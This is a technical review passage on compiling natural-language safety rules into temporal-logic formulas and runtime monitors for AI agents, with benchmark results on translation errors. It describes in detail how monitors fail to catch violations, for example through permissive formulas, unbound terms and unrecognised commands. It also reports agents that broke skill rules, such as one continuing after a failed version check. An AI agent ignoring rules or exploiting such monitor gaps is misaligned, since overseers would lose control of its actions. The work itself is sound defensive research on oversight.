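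| Error | Answers | Intended formula | Written formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always" missing | 64 | G(leak → G shut) | G(leak → shut) | too permissive |
| Another constraint missing | 42 | F dose ∧ G(dose → X G ¬dose) | F(dose ∧ X G ¬dose) | too permissive |
| Temporal operator added or swapped | 25 | closed U stopped | (G closed) U stopped | too strict |
| Right condition at the wrong step | 17 | G(warning → X shut) | G(warning → shut) | incomparable |
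| Wrong connective or proposition | 17 | G(leak → shut) | G(leak ∧ shut) | too strict |
| "Eventually" missing | 13 | G(request → F answer) | G(request → answer) | too strict |

The most common error was a missing "always". In every round, at least one answer to every question had this fault. The mistake is easy to make because English rules often leave the word out. "The door is closed while the train is moving" is plainly meant for the whole journey, but an LTL formula without an outer G applies only to the first step. If a translator drops the G from the backup rule, G(d → (¬e S b)), the resulting formula forbids only the 27 four-step traces that begin with a deletion. It allows the other 54, of which 20 are missed hazards. A shield built from this formula would block a deletion at step 1 but would not intervene after that.

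A translation can also omit an "always" inside a formula. The rule in the first row of the table requires a valve to stay shut permanently after a leak. Without the inner G, the valve may reopen as soon as the sensor stops reporting the leak. Omitting an "always" from the trigger would make a formula stricter, but safety rules rarely have one there, because a shield cannot react to a condition that depends on the whole future.

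The second row shows a subtler omission. Suppose a pump must give a dose exactly once. Some participants translated sentences of this form as "at some point there is a dose, and none after it". They seem to have read "eventually" as referring to the first dose, but the operator F can refer to any dose, so the formula also allows more than one dose, as long as there is a last one. Twelve students in the second round and three in the fourth made this mistake, and it appeared in four of the researchers' answers.

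This error disables the shield completely. However many doses the pump has given, one more dose followed by none would still satisfy the formula. A shield that blocks only actions that make a violation unavoidable would therefore never block a dose. With the intended formula, it could block the second dose.

Added operators tend to have the opposite effect. Under the rule "closed U stopped", a machine's guard stays closed until the blade has stopped. With an extra G, the guard must stay closed forever, unless the blade is already stationary at step 1. A common answer of this type in the study was (G red) U ¬red. By the usual definition of "until", this formula holds on any trace that starts with the red light off, because an until is satisfied at once if its right-hand side is true. Greenman and colleagues nevertheless call it unsatisfiable. A shield built from it would have nothing to enforce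 if the light starts off, and could not satisfy the formula if the light starts on.

Errors about which step a requirement applies to often came from reading "if x, then y" as "if x, then y in the next step". The table's example has the opposite error. The valve must be shut one step after a warning, but the formula requires it to be shut at the moment of the warning and allows it to be open a step later, which causes both false blocks and missed hazards. A missing "eventually" makes a formula too strict, because the system must then answer every request in the step when it arrives.

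The two labels for missing constraints account for 106 of the 206 labels that the researchers assigned to wrong formulas. This figure only approximates how often errors made the formulas too permissive, because the label for "always" also covers a smaller number of answers that added the operator rather than omitting it. The researchers had also chosen sentences likely to produce errors.

### Language models on the same sentences

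In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) gave language models 306 test items derived from the study by Greenman and colleagues and 141 from textbooks and other published sources. Each item came with a list that matched phrases to propositions, so the models only had to assemble the formula. They used three prompt formats. The minimal one listed the LTL symbols, and the detailed one added a grammar and a definition of each operator. In the third, the model had to fill in the formula as the one missing line of a Python program that evaluates formulas on traces.

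The model checker NuSMV tested whether the reference formula implied the model's output and whether the output implied the reference. If both hold, the two formulas allow the same traces, even if they are written differently. If only the reference implies the output, the output is too permissive, and if only the output implies the reference, it is too strict.

Averaged over all settings, 24.4 per cent of the outputs were equivalent to the reference, 34.5 per cent were implied by it and 31.5 per cent implied it. The last two figures include the equivalent outputs, so 10.1 per cent of outputs were weaker than the reference and 7.1 per cent were stronger.

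| Output compared with the reference | Share of outputs |
|---|---|
| Equivalent | 24.4% |
| Too permissive | 10.1% |
| Too strict | 7.1% |
| Incomparable or unusable | 58.4% |

The subtraction requires the three figures to have the same denominator, and they appear to. Each is an average over the same two sets of sentences, and the first three rows add up to 41.6 per cent, which fits within the roughly 49 per cent of outputs that were well-formed formulas. Most of the last row therefore consists of unusable outputs.

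Danso and colleagues interpret their figures as a tendency towards over-specification, meaning formulas that are too strict. Their definitions suggest the opposite, because the larger figure counts outputs that the reference implies, and these can't be stricter than the reference. They also use "completeness" for this implication in one table and for its converse in others, so the labels may be mixed up. If the definitions printed with the results are right, the errors lean slightly towards permissiveness.

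The scores are now dated. The seven models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, lowered the average because NuSMV could not compare more than half of their outputs with the reference. GPT-4o, which rarely had this problem, scored between 49 and 55 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 61 and 64 per cent with the Python format. Averages by format were 32 per cent for the minimal and detailed prompts and 46 per cent for the Python one. All three exceed the overall average of 24.4 per cent, so they must use a different denominator.

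Adding a full grammar and a definition of every operator barely improved the average, but changing the format to a Python program raised it by 14 points. This may be because models were trained on a lot of Python, or because they have to build the formula one operator at a time. Most of the remaining errors concerned the scope of temporal operators, for example in sentences containing "after the last state in which". Models also swapped "always" and "eventually".

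Monitors often use past operators, so Danso and colleagues also tested sentences rephrased to refer to earlier steps. They describe this task as slightly harder, but the average for each prompt format was higher than with future operators. The averages were 44 per cent for the minimal prompt, 45 for the detailed one and 53 for the Python one. Both sets of results include models that often produced unusable output, so the comparison is only weak evidence for preferring either style when translating.

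They then tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 56 of the original items. The counts can be worked out from the published percentages, and here the denominators match exactly. When the prompt supplied the propositions but no worked examples, NuSMV could compare 54 formulas. Of these, 25 were equivalent to the reference, 14 were too permissive, 4 were too strict and 11 were incomparable. The team tried six combinations of prompts, and too-permissive formulas outnumbered too-strict ones in all six, by 68 to 30 in total. The six runs used the same sentences, so they are not independent, and the direction again depends on the labels being right. But the tendency toward too-permissive formulas is much clearer here than in the overall average.

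The same model translated 56 security requirements, such as when a session stays valid and when a user must log in again. When the model was given the propositions, 38 to 59 per cent of the comparable formulas were equivalent to the reference. The best result corresponds to 19 of 32, so 24 of the 56 requirements were left out of the comparison. When the model had to choose its own propositions, the range was 40 to 47 per cent, after the researchers had matched its choices to the reference by hand. The two implication figures for these requirements have different denominators, so comparing them does not show whether errors were more common in one direction than the other.

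### Which sentences newer models still get wrong

Most of the sentences in these tests come from exercises, but *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) used 15 requirements from seven real specification documents. Six models translated each requirement five times, and the researchers judged the 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was right on the first attempt 83 per cent of the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 81 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 75 per cent. GPT 5-mini had the lowest score of the six, at 63 per cent.

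Two requirements caused far more trouble than the others. One permits a manual override except under two named conditions, and the models translated it correctly in only 17 per cent of attempts. GPT 5-mini, for example, wrote a formula of this form, where c1 and c2 are the two conditions:

G((selected ∧ ¬c1 ∧ ¬c2) → X permitted)

This requires the system to permit the override when neither condition holds. When either condition does hold, the left side of the arrow is false and the formula is true whatever the system does, so a shield would allow the override in exactly the situations where the rule forbids it. The prohibition itself, G((c1 ∨ c2) → ¬permitted), is missing. Retrying did not help much, as four of the six models failed all five attempts.

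The other requirement allows only the person who started a call to talk and restricts everyone else to listening. The models translated it correctly in 27 per cent of attempts, and many of the formulas covered the talker or the listeners but not both. All six models always correctly translated a rule about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happens, although Newcomb and Ochoa had rated it as hard. That sentence is long, but its parts correspond closely to "if" and "until". The sentences the models get wrong are often short ones that grant a permission and only imply the matching prohibition.

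The notes on the roughly 115 wrong formulas also give evidence about the direction of errors, without relying on anyone's labels for implications. The most common fault, found in 32 formulas, was leaving out part of the requirement. In 23, the formula could be true even though the system had violated the requirement. Only 7 contained an implication that the requirement did not. A formula can have more than one of these faults, and leaving out a phrase that limits when the rule applies makes the formula stricter. Still, as with the students, omissions were much more common than additions. Another 29 formulas had badly formulated propositions, a separate problem that can arise even when the temporal structure is right.

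Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on artificial sentences in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They generated 897 different formulas at random and added 578 rewritten versions of them. They turned each formula into stilted English by fixed rules and had three language models paraphrase it, producing 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. With a few worked examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 69 per cent correctly, GPT-5.5 67 per cent and GPT-5.4 59 per cent.

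Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. In Bayat and colleagues' tests, the best predictor of failure was the size of the smallest automaton they could find for the formula, a rough measure of how much memory a monitor would need. The length of the English sentence hardly mattered once they controlled for the formula's complexity. Some of these random formulas are much more complex than any real safety rule, so the average accuracy probably understates how well the models would do on an ordinary rulebook.

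When the researchers replaced the abstract propositions with coloured regions that a robot could visit, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 fell to 48 per cent, because the model also had to work out which phrases referred to which propositions. The rest of the process was much more reliable. The software found a controller for 97 per cent of the correctly translated instructions it could handle, and every controller satisfied its formula.

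| Test | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 15 real requirements, first attempt | GPT 5.2 | 83% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% |
| 5,900 generated sentences, with examples | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 67% |
| Robot navigation instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |
| 56 security requirements, propositions supplied | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38–59% |

Readers can't rank the models by comparing rows, because each test used different sentences and a different standard of correctness. The models all date from mid-2026 or earlier, and later ones may do better.

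An older result shows how quickly unaided models have improved and how much the method matters. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, one for pointing the craft or its solar panels at the sun and one for managing propulsion. When simply told to translate them, GPT-4o got 49 right. It found 98.5 per cent of the atomic propositions, so its errors were mainly in combining them. Ma and colleagues then had the same model break each sentence into a tree of scopes, relations and propositions, from which a fixed program built the formula. This raised accuracy from 43.8 to 88.4 per cent.

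On standard academic test sentences, the same method scored between 94.5 and 96.7 per cent. The spacecraft requirements were almost three times as long on average, and 63 per cent of them had at least two layers of nested logic, compared with 10 per cent of the academic sentences. A score on academic sentences is therefore a poor guide to performance on industrial requirements. Even the spacecraft set was easier than the documents it came from, because the researchers left out requirements with explicit time limits, such as a response within five seconds.

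Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. They found that, for open-ended task domains, none achieved an error rate below 10 per cent in the meaning of the translated formulas. The figures in the table are consistent with this. Such error rates matter more for a rulebook than for a single rule. If a translator gets each rule right 83 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 2 per cent chance of getting all 20 rules in a rulebook right. At 95 per cent per rule, the chance is still only 36 per cent.

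### Errors and ambiguous sentences

All these rates count only one formula per sentence as correct, but some sentences have more than one reasonable reading. A formula that fits none of them is an error that a better translator would avoid, but the translator may have done nothing wrong if the formula fits a reading the writer did not intend. A shield built from the formula is equally faulty in both cases, but fixing the second requires the writer to say which reading was meant.

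One of the sentences Greenman and colleagues gave students stated that the blue light "will turn on". They meant that the light is on now or at some later time (F blue). Some students wrote ¬blue ∧ F blue, because a light can only turn on if it is off first. Greenman and colleagues gave such answers a separate label. In the second round, 18 answers received it, about one in seven of the wrong formulas. Without them, the students' error rate would have been about 41 per cent instead of 47. Greenman and colleagues then reworded some of the questions, and only one answer received the label in the two later rounds.

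Reference formulas can be debatable too. One of the spacecraft requirements states that the attitude angle shall be a weighted average of two modules' readings "unless" the system switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. GPT-4o treated the exceptions as conditions to check at each step:

G((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) → average)

The reference is G(dual → (average U (single ∨ gps))). GPT-4o's version is more permissive than the reference because it stops requiring the average as soon as the *dual* signal drops, even if neither exception has occurred. But the reference uses a strong until, which requires the system to switch modules or regain GPS at some point. A spacecraft that used both modules correctly for its whole life would violate it. On an ordinary reading of "unless", the English sentence doesn't require this, so a weak until would fit it better.

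Another of their examples errs in the other direction, with a translation stricter than the reference. The requirement is that in a certain mode the output "will be set" to one of four navigation methods. GPT-4o's formula requires one of the four settings as soon as the mode is active, but the reference formula includes an "eventually", which gives the system time to choose. Ma and colleagues count GPT-4o's formula as an error because a real system needs that time. The English sentence does not mention the delay, so a translator would have to know something about spacecraft to allow for it. Of the two formulas, a shield built by the usual method could enforce only GPT-4o's.

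A test sentence may be worded incorrectly. Bayat and colleagues inspected the paraphrases that none of their five models had translated correctly and rewrote the faulty ones, which made up 29.3 per cent of all paraphrases. This raised the average score by 9 points without examples in the prompt and by 11 points with them. About a fifth of the apparent translation errors disappeared after the rewriting. The share caused by faulty wording is uncertain, because the researchers did not check sentences that at least one model had translated correctly, and the rewritten sentences may also be easier to translate.

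Test results differ partly because the tests handle ambiguous requirements differently. Newcomb and Ochoa wrote a reference formula for each requirement but accepted any formula that captured the meaning. Danso and colleagues and Bayat and colleagues used automatic checkers that reject any formula not equivalent to the reference, even if it faithfully translates another reading of the requirement. Human judges can make the opposite mistake and accept a plausible formula that the requirement's writer did not intend.

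Ambiguity can do as much damage as a plain error. The backup rule, "delete only if a backup was made since the last edit", does not settle whether the first deletion needs a backup if nobody has edited anything yet. Its owner wants one, but a translator could just as reasonably conclude that without an edit there is nothing new to back up, and write

G(d → ((¬e S b) ∨ ¬O e)),

which also permits a deletion if there has been no edit so far. Of the 81 four-step traces, this formula allows 55, compared with 34 for the owner's reading. A shield built from it would miss 21 hazards, three times as many as the formula that leaves out "since the last edit" altogether. If the owner had meant the looser reading, the formula that this report treats as correct would be the faulty one, with 21 false blocks.

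## Tying the formula's terms to what the monitor can observe

A translator who has chosen the right reading of the backup rule and written G(d → (¬e S b)) must still specify what counts as a deletion, a backup and an edit. A coding agent can delete a file with a dedicated tool, a shell command or a script it has just written. If the binding for d covers only the dedicated tool, the shield lets the other two kinds of deletion through even though the formula is correct.

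Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often a language model makes mistakes of this kind. Their compiler turns a company's written policy into rules that each pair a condition with the tools it applies to. A model with 26 billion parameters drafted 79 candidate rules from a simulated airline's policy and 53 from a simulated retailer's, including repeats. Automatic checks found structural defects in 37 per cent of the airline candidates and 13 per cent of the retail ones. One retail rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool.

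Other rules worked but covered the wrong calls. The retail policy requires the customer's confirmation before certain changes, but the compiled rule left out the tool that changes a customer's address. In the tests, 40 forbidden calls got past the retail rules. Nine were calls to this tool, and another four reused the approval for one of those nine.

An airline rule had the opposite fault. The policy forbids changing the flights in a basic economy booking but allows the customer to change cabin. One tool makes both kinds of change, and the rule blocked every call to it for these bookings, including permitted cabin changes. The hand-written reference rules that Yu and colleagues used for comparison were tied to the tool in the same way, so the comparison could not reveal the mistake.

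The same condition can be right for one tool and wrong for another. In an early version of the rules for a telephone company, the instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. On recorded runs where the agent completed its task, this rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition made sense for the tool that restores a suspended line, where it blocked none of 44 calls.

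### Building the vocabulary from the run

*VIGIL* describes a monitor that builds its vocabulary from an agent's tool calls. It monitors agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that come with written rules. The monitor turns each tool call into an event with four fields: the action, its arguments labelled by name, whether it succeeded, and a shortened record of its output. Reading a file produces the same kind of event whether the agent uses a shell command or a dedicated tool. The monitor identifies arguments by using a catalogue of common commands and parsing the skill's scripts. The actions, argument names and values in these events form the vocabulary for that run.

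Next, a language model (Claude Opus 4.6 in the tests) drafts formal rules from the written rules and the vocabulary. Its prompt limits it to that vocabulary and bars it from judging whether the agent broke a rule. Ordinary code then checks that each draft is well formed and uses only terms from the vocabulary.

A solver checks each rule separately by testing whether the facts of the run and the rule's requirement can both be true. If they cannot, the agent has broken the rule, and the solver returns a smallest set of contradictory conditions, which identifies the offending event. In live use, the monitor runs this check before a proposed call takes effect and can block the call. If a rule requires a later step, the monitor checks that rule when the run ends.

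Each formal rule combines patterns that match events with a form that relates those events in time. The backup rule needs two formal rules, one that permits a deletion only after a backup and one that forbids any deletion after an edit until the agent makes another backup. Together they allow the same traces as G(d → (¬e S b)).

### Requiring the same object

The backup rule covers a single folder, so any earlier backup permits a deletion. With several folders, the agent must have backed up the same folder it deletes. Suppose an agent takes three steps, each of which backs up or deletes one of two folders, A and B. This makes 4³ = 64 possible traces. If a backup of either folder permits deleting either one, the first step must be a backup and the other two can be anything, so the rule allows 2 × 16 = 32 traces.

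The linked rule, which requires a backup of the same folder before each deletion, allows fewer traces. Suppose the agent first backs up A. If it then backs up A again or deletes A, it has three choices for the last step. If it backs up B, it has four. That gives 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 continuations, and the same number after a first backup of B, so the linked rule allows 20 traces. The unlinked rule therefore misses 12 hazardous traces, including those that begin with backing up A and then deleting B.

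VIGIL links two steps by giving both the same variable. Its main example is an agent that processes dashcam video for a self-driving car. The agent estimates the camera's motion, uses the estimate to find moving objects, and checks the final file. One rule requires the agent to validate an intermediate result before another skill uses it, but the agent never validates the motion estimate. The formal rule allows a step to use x only after an earlier step has validated x. Without the variable, an earlier check of an unrelated file would satisfy the rule.

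This link tests whether two recorded values are equal, which can be too strict. If the agent backs up the folder "/project" and then deletes "/project/notes.txt", the values differ, so the rule would block the deletion even though the backup contains the file. The same would happen with two spellings of one path, unless the monitor first converted them to a common form.

*Sapien* (2026) allows more flexible links, because a language model writes the conditions on arguments as Python functions. Such a function could test whether one path lies inside another. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the example policy blocks a payment before the agent has read the list of invoices, a payment to a different vendor, and a payment of an invented amount. A rule about order alone would catch only the first. However, the binding then includes program code, which can have its own errors.

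A third approach limits which past events a rule covers. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) applies operators such as "previously" and "since" only to events that concern one user, conversation or resource, so "the previous observation of this order" cannot refer to a different customer's order.

### When a term matches nothing

VIGIL treats its record of a run as complete. If a term in a rule has no counterpart in the vocabulary, no event matches it and every condition on it is false. This is right when the agent skipped a step. If the agent made no backup, "a backup happened earlier" should be false. But the condition is also false if the agent made a backup with a program the monitor does not recognise.

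The consequence depends on where the term stands in the rule. The rule "p only after q" becomes the following requirement for every event e, where e₁, e₂ and so on are the events before e:

p(e) → (q(e₁) ∨ q(e₂) ∨ …)

If nothing matches p, the left side is always false and the rule holds whatever the agent does. If nothing matches q, the right side is always false and every p breaks the rule. The same reasoning applies to the other forms.

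| Rule | Term with no match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| p never happens | p | vacuous |
| p only after q | p | vacuous |
| | q | the monitor flags every p |
| every p leads to a later q, with or without a limit on the number of events | p | vacuous |
| | q | the monitor flags every p |
| the last p must be resolved by q | p | vacuous |
| | q | the monitor flags the last p |
| after p, no r until q | p or r | vacuous |
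| | q | the monitor flags any r after p |

When the monitor flags a missing required step, the flag is correct if the step never happened, but it is a false block if the step happened under a name that the binding does not cover. Likewise, a vacuous rule is harmless in a run where the forbidden action never occurred, but it misses the hazard if the action occurred in a form that the monitor did not recognise.

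VIGIL can also report that it cannot bind a clause. Its prompt has the language model mark such a clause "Unsupported", so the operator learns that the monitor is not enforcing it, and the checking code rejects drafts with invalid terms. This is the wrong outcome for a skipped step, though. In a run that skips the backup required before a deletion, the vocabulary contains no backup action. If the model writes the rule anyway, with a term that matches nothing, the monitor flags the deletion, but if it marks the clause as unsupported, the deletion goes ahead and the operator receives only a notice that the clause is not enforced.

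Missing data causes a similar problem. Suppose a rule forbids payments to recipients marked as blocked, and the record for one recipient has no such field. If a missing field makes the condition false, the payment goes through. Sankar and colleagues instead treat missing or malformed data as an error and deny the call. This closes the gap but wrongly blocks more calls. Their system also stops any tool whose effects it cannot model, such as general shell commands. Calls to such tools made up 13 per cent of the calls it stopped in one set of tests with attacks. A person reviewed and corrected the rules by hand, but the guarantee still depends on software reporting the environment's state accurately.

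### What VIGIL found

The main test of VIGIL used 152 recorded agent runs that people had labelled. In 72, the agent broke one of a skill's written rules, and in 80 it did not. VIGIL found 69 of the 72 violations (95.8 per cent) and raised false alarms on 8 of the 80 benign runs (10 per cent). The researchers compared VIGIL with a language model that judged the whole run and with two systems, AgentSpec and Progent, that judge each action as the agent proposes it.

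| System | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language-model judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

All 47 of Progent's false alarms occurred because its lists of permitted calls left out harmless ones, so the binding covered too little. The comparison favours VIGIL because violations in the test runs depend on the order of steps and the objects those steps share, and the researchers gave the two action-level systems no memory of earlier steps. In AgentDojo, a test of attacks on agents, a single call usually reveals the violation. On 629 AgentDojo runs, VIGIL found 298 violations with 35 false alarms, and the language-model judge found 297 with 34.

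The researchers also left out runs whose written rule was ambiguous or whose trace lacked the evidence for a verdict. Binding is hardest in those runs, so error rates may be higher in ordinary use.

*VIGIL* measures how much binding contributed by testing a version of the monitor that had access to the agent's actions but not their arguments. Without the arguments, a rule about deleting one particular folder became a rule about deleting in general, or was lost. In these runs, the monitor found 46 violations instead of 69, and false alarms rose from 8 to 13. Recall, the share of violations found, fell by 31.9 percentage points to 63.9 per cent. Another version kept the arguments but drafted its rules without a structured intermediate form, which helps preserve the order of actions and conditions on the final result. It still found 65 violations, with 10 false alarms.

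One of the eight false alarms came from a rule about bulk changes to a calendar. The language model left out the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment. The vocabulary check could not catch this, because the shorter rule used only valid terms. If the model had kept the word but tied it to a field that no event contains, the rule would never have applied, and the monitor would have missed violations instead. The violations it actually missed involved steps it could not observe.

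The researchers then ran the monitor on 216 executions of published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. It raised 44 alerts, and they confirmed 34 as violations. A Databricks skill tells the agent to stop unless its command-line program is at least version 0.292.0. In one run the agent checked the version, got a result that did not meet the condition, and carried on. The monitor caught this because its rule required the check's output to confirm the version, whereas a rule that required only an earlier check would have accepted the run.

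Another set of skills, from the security company Trail of Bits, covers two testing programs that must run without a memory limit in a certain mode. Each program has its own option for turning the limit off, so a binding that recognises only one option would flag correct use of the other program.

Drafting the rules takes about four seconds per run, and *VIGIL* suggests storing them for reuse with the same skill. But a stored rule contains only the actions from the run it was written for. If the agent later deletes files with a command that the monitor records as a different action, the stored rule will not apply.

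### Scoring the binding separately

Many tests of translation miss binding errors because they supply a list that matches phrases to propositions, as Danso and colleagues did. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that separately scores how well a translator finds the phrases that describe actions, arranges them in a formula, and matches each phrase to an action and object in a simulated setting. The three settings are a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights. In one warehouse sentence, "long chair" refers to the object *bench*, and "glass for alcoholic beverage" refers to *wine_glass*.

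A small model trained for this task arranged every formula correctly in all three settings when given phrases that were already marked. The three general models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, had much more trouble matching the phrases.

| Setting | Formula structure correct, best system | Phrases matched correctly, range over models and prompts | Whole translation correct, best system |
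|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 100% | 56.9–82.3% | 54.4% |
| Traffic lights | 100% | 27.9–69.5% | 60.1% |
| Warehouse | 100% | 13.6–34.4% | 46.2% |

The last column probably overstates how well the systems perform. In the warehouse, no model matched every phrase correctly in more than 13 per cent of sentences, yet the best overall score is 46.2 per cent. The overall scores are almost identical to another measure that English and colleagues report, the share of formulas that accept one good example trace and reject one bad one. A formula with a wrongly matched term can pass that test by luck.

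These models are old, and a method designed for the task does far better. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *GinSign*, trained a small model to choose the action first and then pick from the objects that fit it. On the same benchmark, their method got between 93.4 and 98.3 per cent of complete formulas right. An earlier system, Lang2LTL, scored 100 per cent when binding was not tested and between 38.8 and 73.6 per cent when it was. GinSign always identified the right action, so its remaining errors were in choosing the object. The benchmark's sentences come from 43 templates with a fixed list of objects, which is an easier problem than a company's changing collection of files and tools.

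Translations of safety rules for laboratory robots show a similar gap between capturing when a rule applies and capturing what it requires. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) translates safety instructions into the substances involved, the actions covered and the condition to check. A warning against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, for example, must also cover pouring and transferring. On rules from sources absent from the model's training data, the best system scored 79.4 out of 100 for the actions covered, on a measure that penalises both omissions and additions, but it reproduced the exact condition in only 23.1 per cent of cases.

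Better translation would not have removed all the errors. Monitors built from correct human labels still missed 16 of 70 unsafe simulated scenarios because the software had no check for the hazard, such as one that tracks the heat from a chemical reaction.

### Turning "more than 20%" into a check

A threshold needs a sensor reading and a unit as well as a number. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes a system that checks an in-car assistant's actions before they take effect. The assistant's policy requires it to close any windows "open more than 20%" when it turns on the air conditioning. A language model compiles this rule into five parts: the tool that reads the window positions, the pattern *window_\*_position* for the readings' names, the comparison ">", the number 20, and the command that closes the matching window.

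Suppose the readings are 25 for the driver's window, 100 for the front passenger's, and 0 and 10 for the rear ones. If the assistant proposes only to turn on the air conditioning, the system returns two more commands, one for each front window. The system also predicts the effect of the proposed actions, so if the assistant proposes to open every window to 50 per cent with the air conditioning on, the predicted readings all exceed 20 and the system requires all four windows to close.

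An error in any of the five parts would change what the rule does. If the sensor measured how far each window was closed, the same four readings would mean that the windows were 75, 0, 100 and 90 per cent open. The system would order the assistant to close the two front windows, though one was already shut, and leave the two widest open. If the readings ran from 0 to 1, none could exceed 20, so the rule would never apply. The rule would also miss a sunroof if the name of its reading didn't match the pattern.

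The software checks the closing command against the tool's declared arguments, so it can reject a command for a window that does not exist. A rule that fails this check becomes advice, which a second language model may discard. If one of the system's checks crashes, that counts as no objection, whereas Sankar and colleagues deny a call when a check fails. Bouchekir and colleagues also note that their checks produce no objection when no compiled rule covers the task.

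The whole system had three attempts at each of 30 unseen tasks from CAR-bench, a test for in-car assistants. It succeeded at least once on 80 per cent of the tasks, compared with 66.7 per cent for the organisers' baseline. It succeeded on all three attempts on 53.3 per cent, compared with 50 per cent, a difference of one task. The system also includes 25 other checks and a language-model critic, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the compiled policy.

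## What happens when the wrong formula is enforced

Very few studies have enforced machine-translated safety rules without correcting them and then measured what the agent did. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) has the clearest comparison, between runs of the same household tasks with unchecked formulas and with formulas that experts had checked.

The agent was a simulated robot in a home, and GPT-4 chose its actions one at a time. Each of the 20 tasks, such as putting salmon in the fridge, came with five safety rules in English, and each run applied one to five of them. In one set of tests, every rule concerned visits to four rooms, such as which room the robot had to enter first. In the other set, rules could also concern objects, such as requiring the robot to close the fridge after opening it.

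GPT-4 also translated each rule into LTL. Software joined the formulas with "and" and compiled them into an automaton, which the researchers call a safety chip. The chip works as a shield, except that when it blocks an action, GPT-4 receives an explanation and chooses again. For comparison, the team ran the robot with no rules, and with the English rules in GPT-4's prompt but no chip.

| Condition | Four rooms: task succeeded | Four rooms: safe | Rooms and objects: task succeeded | Rooms and objects: safe |
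|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| English rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The unchecked chip prevented most violations despite its translation errors. Unsafe runs fell from 62 to 16 per cent in the four-room tests and from 70 to 6 per cent in the other tests. But the robot also failed at more tasks than it did with no rules, which Yang and colleagues attribute to mistranslated rules. Both safety and task success can fall when some formulas in a run are too permissive and others too strict, or when a single formula is incomparable with its rule.

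The paper reports safety and success separately, but the two figures limit how many runs could have achieved both. In the four-room tests, between 60 and 76 per cent of runs with the unchecked chip were both safe and successful. With the rules only in the prompt, the figure was 56 per cent, so the unchecked chip may have been only slightly better. In the tests with objects, the range was 82 to 88 per cent, again compared with 56 per cent with the rules only in the prompt.

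Surprisingly, the simpler rules gave the worse results. This may be because the robot could hardly avoid walking through the four rooms, so a wrong formula about a room usually affected the run. The homes contained 105 objects on average, and a wrong formula about an object the robot never touches often has no effect. The paper doesn't state how many formulas the experts corrected, so we can't calculate the harm per mistranslation. It also doesn't state the number of runs. Every percentage is even, which would fit 50 runs per figure, and the 84 per cent would then mean eight unsafe runs.

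### Which formulas defined "safe"

A run counted as safe if the robot never entered an invalid state of "the automaton". The paper does not specify which formulas that automaton came from, but they were most likely the experts' formulas throughout. If the unchecked formulas had defined safety for the unchecked chip, the chip should have scored 100 per cent, because it blocks every action that leads to an invalid state. A faulty blocking mechanism is an unlikely explanation for the lower scores, because the same mechanism scored 100 per cent with checked formulas.

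On that reading, the figures of 84 and 94 per cent measure a real difference between GPT-4's translations and the experts' formulas. The 100 per cent was almost guaranteed, because the chip enforced the same formulas that defined the score. It shows that the blocking worked, and the 98 per cent success rate shows that the tasks could usually still be completed under the rules. Neither figure shows whether the experts' formulas matched the English rules. The mismatch was probably small here, because LTL experts had also written the English. It could be larger in a company where a safety officer writes the rule and an engineer approves the formula.

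### "Don't do A before B"

The experts' formulas matter even more because the paper translates the same kind of sentence in two ways. In a figure, it translates "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" with a strong until, ¬pie U fish. In the appendix, it uses a weak until for the same pattern, as in "don't go to bedside table before going to bookshelf".

If the robot's task is only to walk to the bathroom, it needs neither the pie nor the fish. The weak until lets it ignore both, but the strong until is satisfied only if the fish ends up in the fridge. The safety chip lets the robot finish only when the automaton is in an accepting state, so under the strong until the robot would have to put the fish away before stopping, and in a home without fish it could never stop. A shield that enforces only the safety part of a formula would treat the two versions alike.

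One of the paper's examples shows how much work such an obligation can add. A robot had to deliver a book and put it on the shelf after nine actions. The chip then blocked two attempts to stop, and the robot took eight more actions to put some mail on a table and visit a television and a statue. The rules did require those errands, but a strong until written by mistake would impose errands that nobody wanted.

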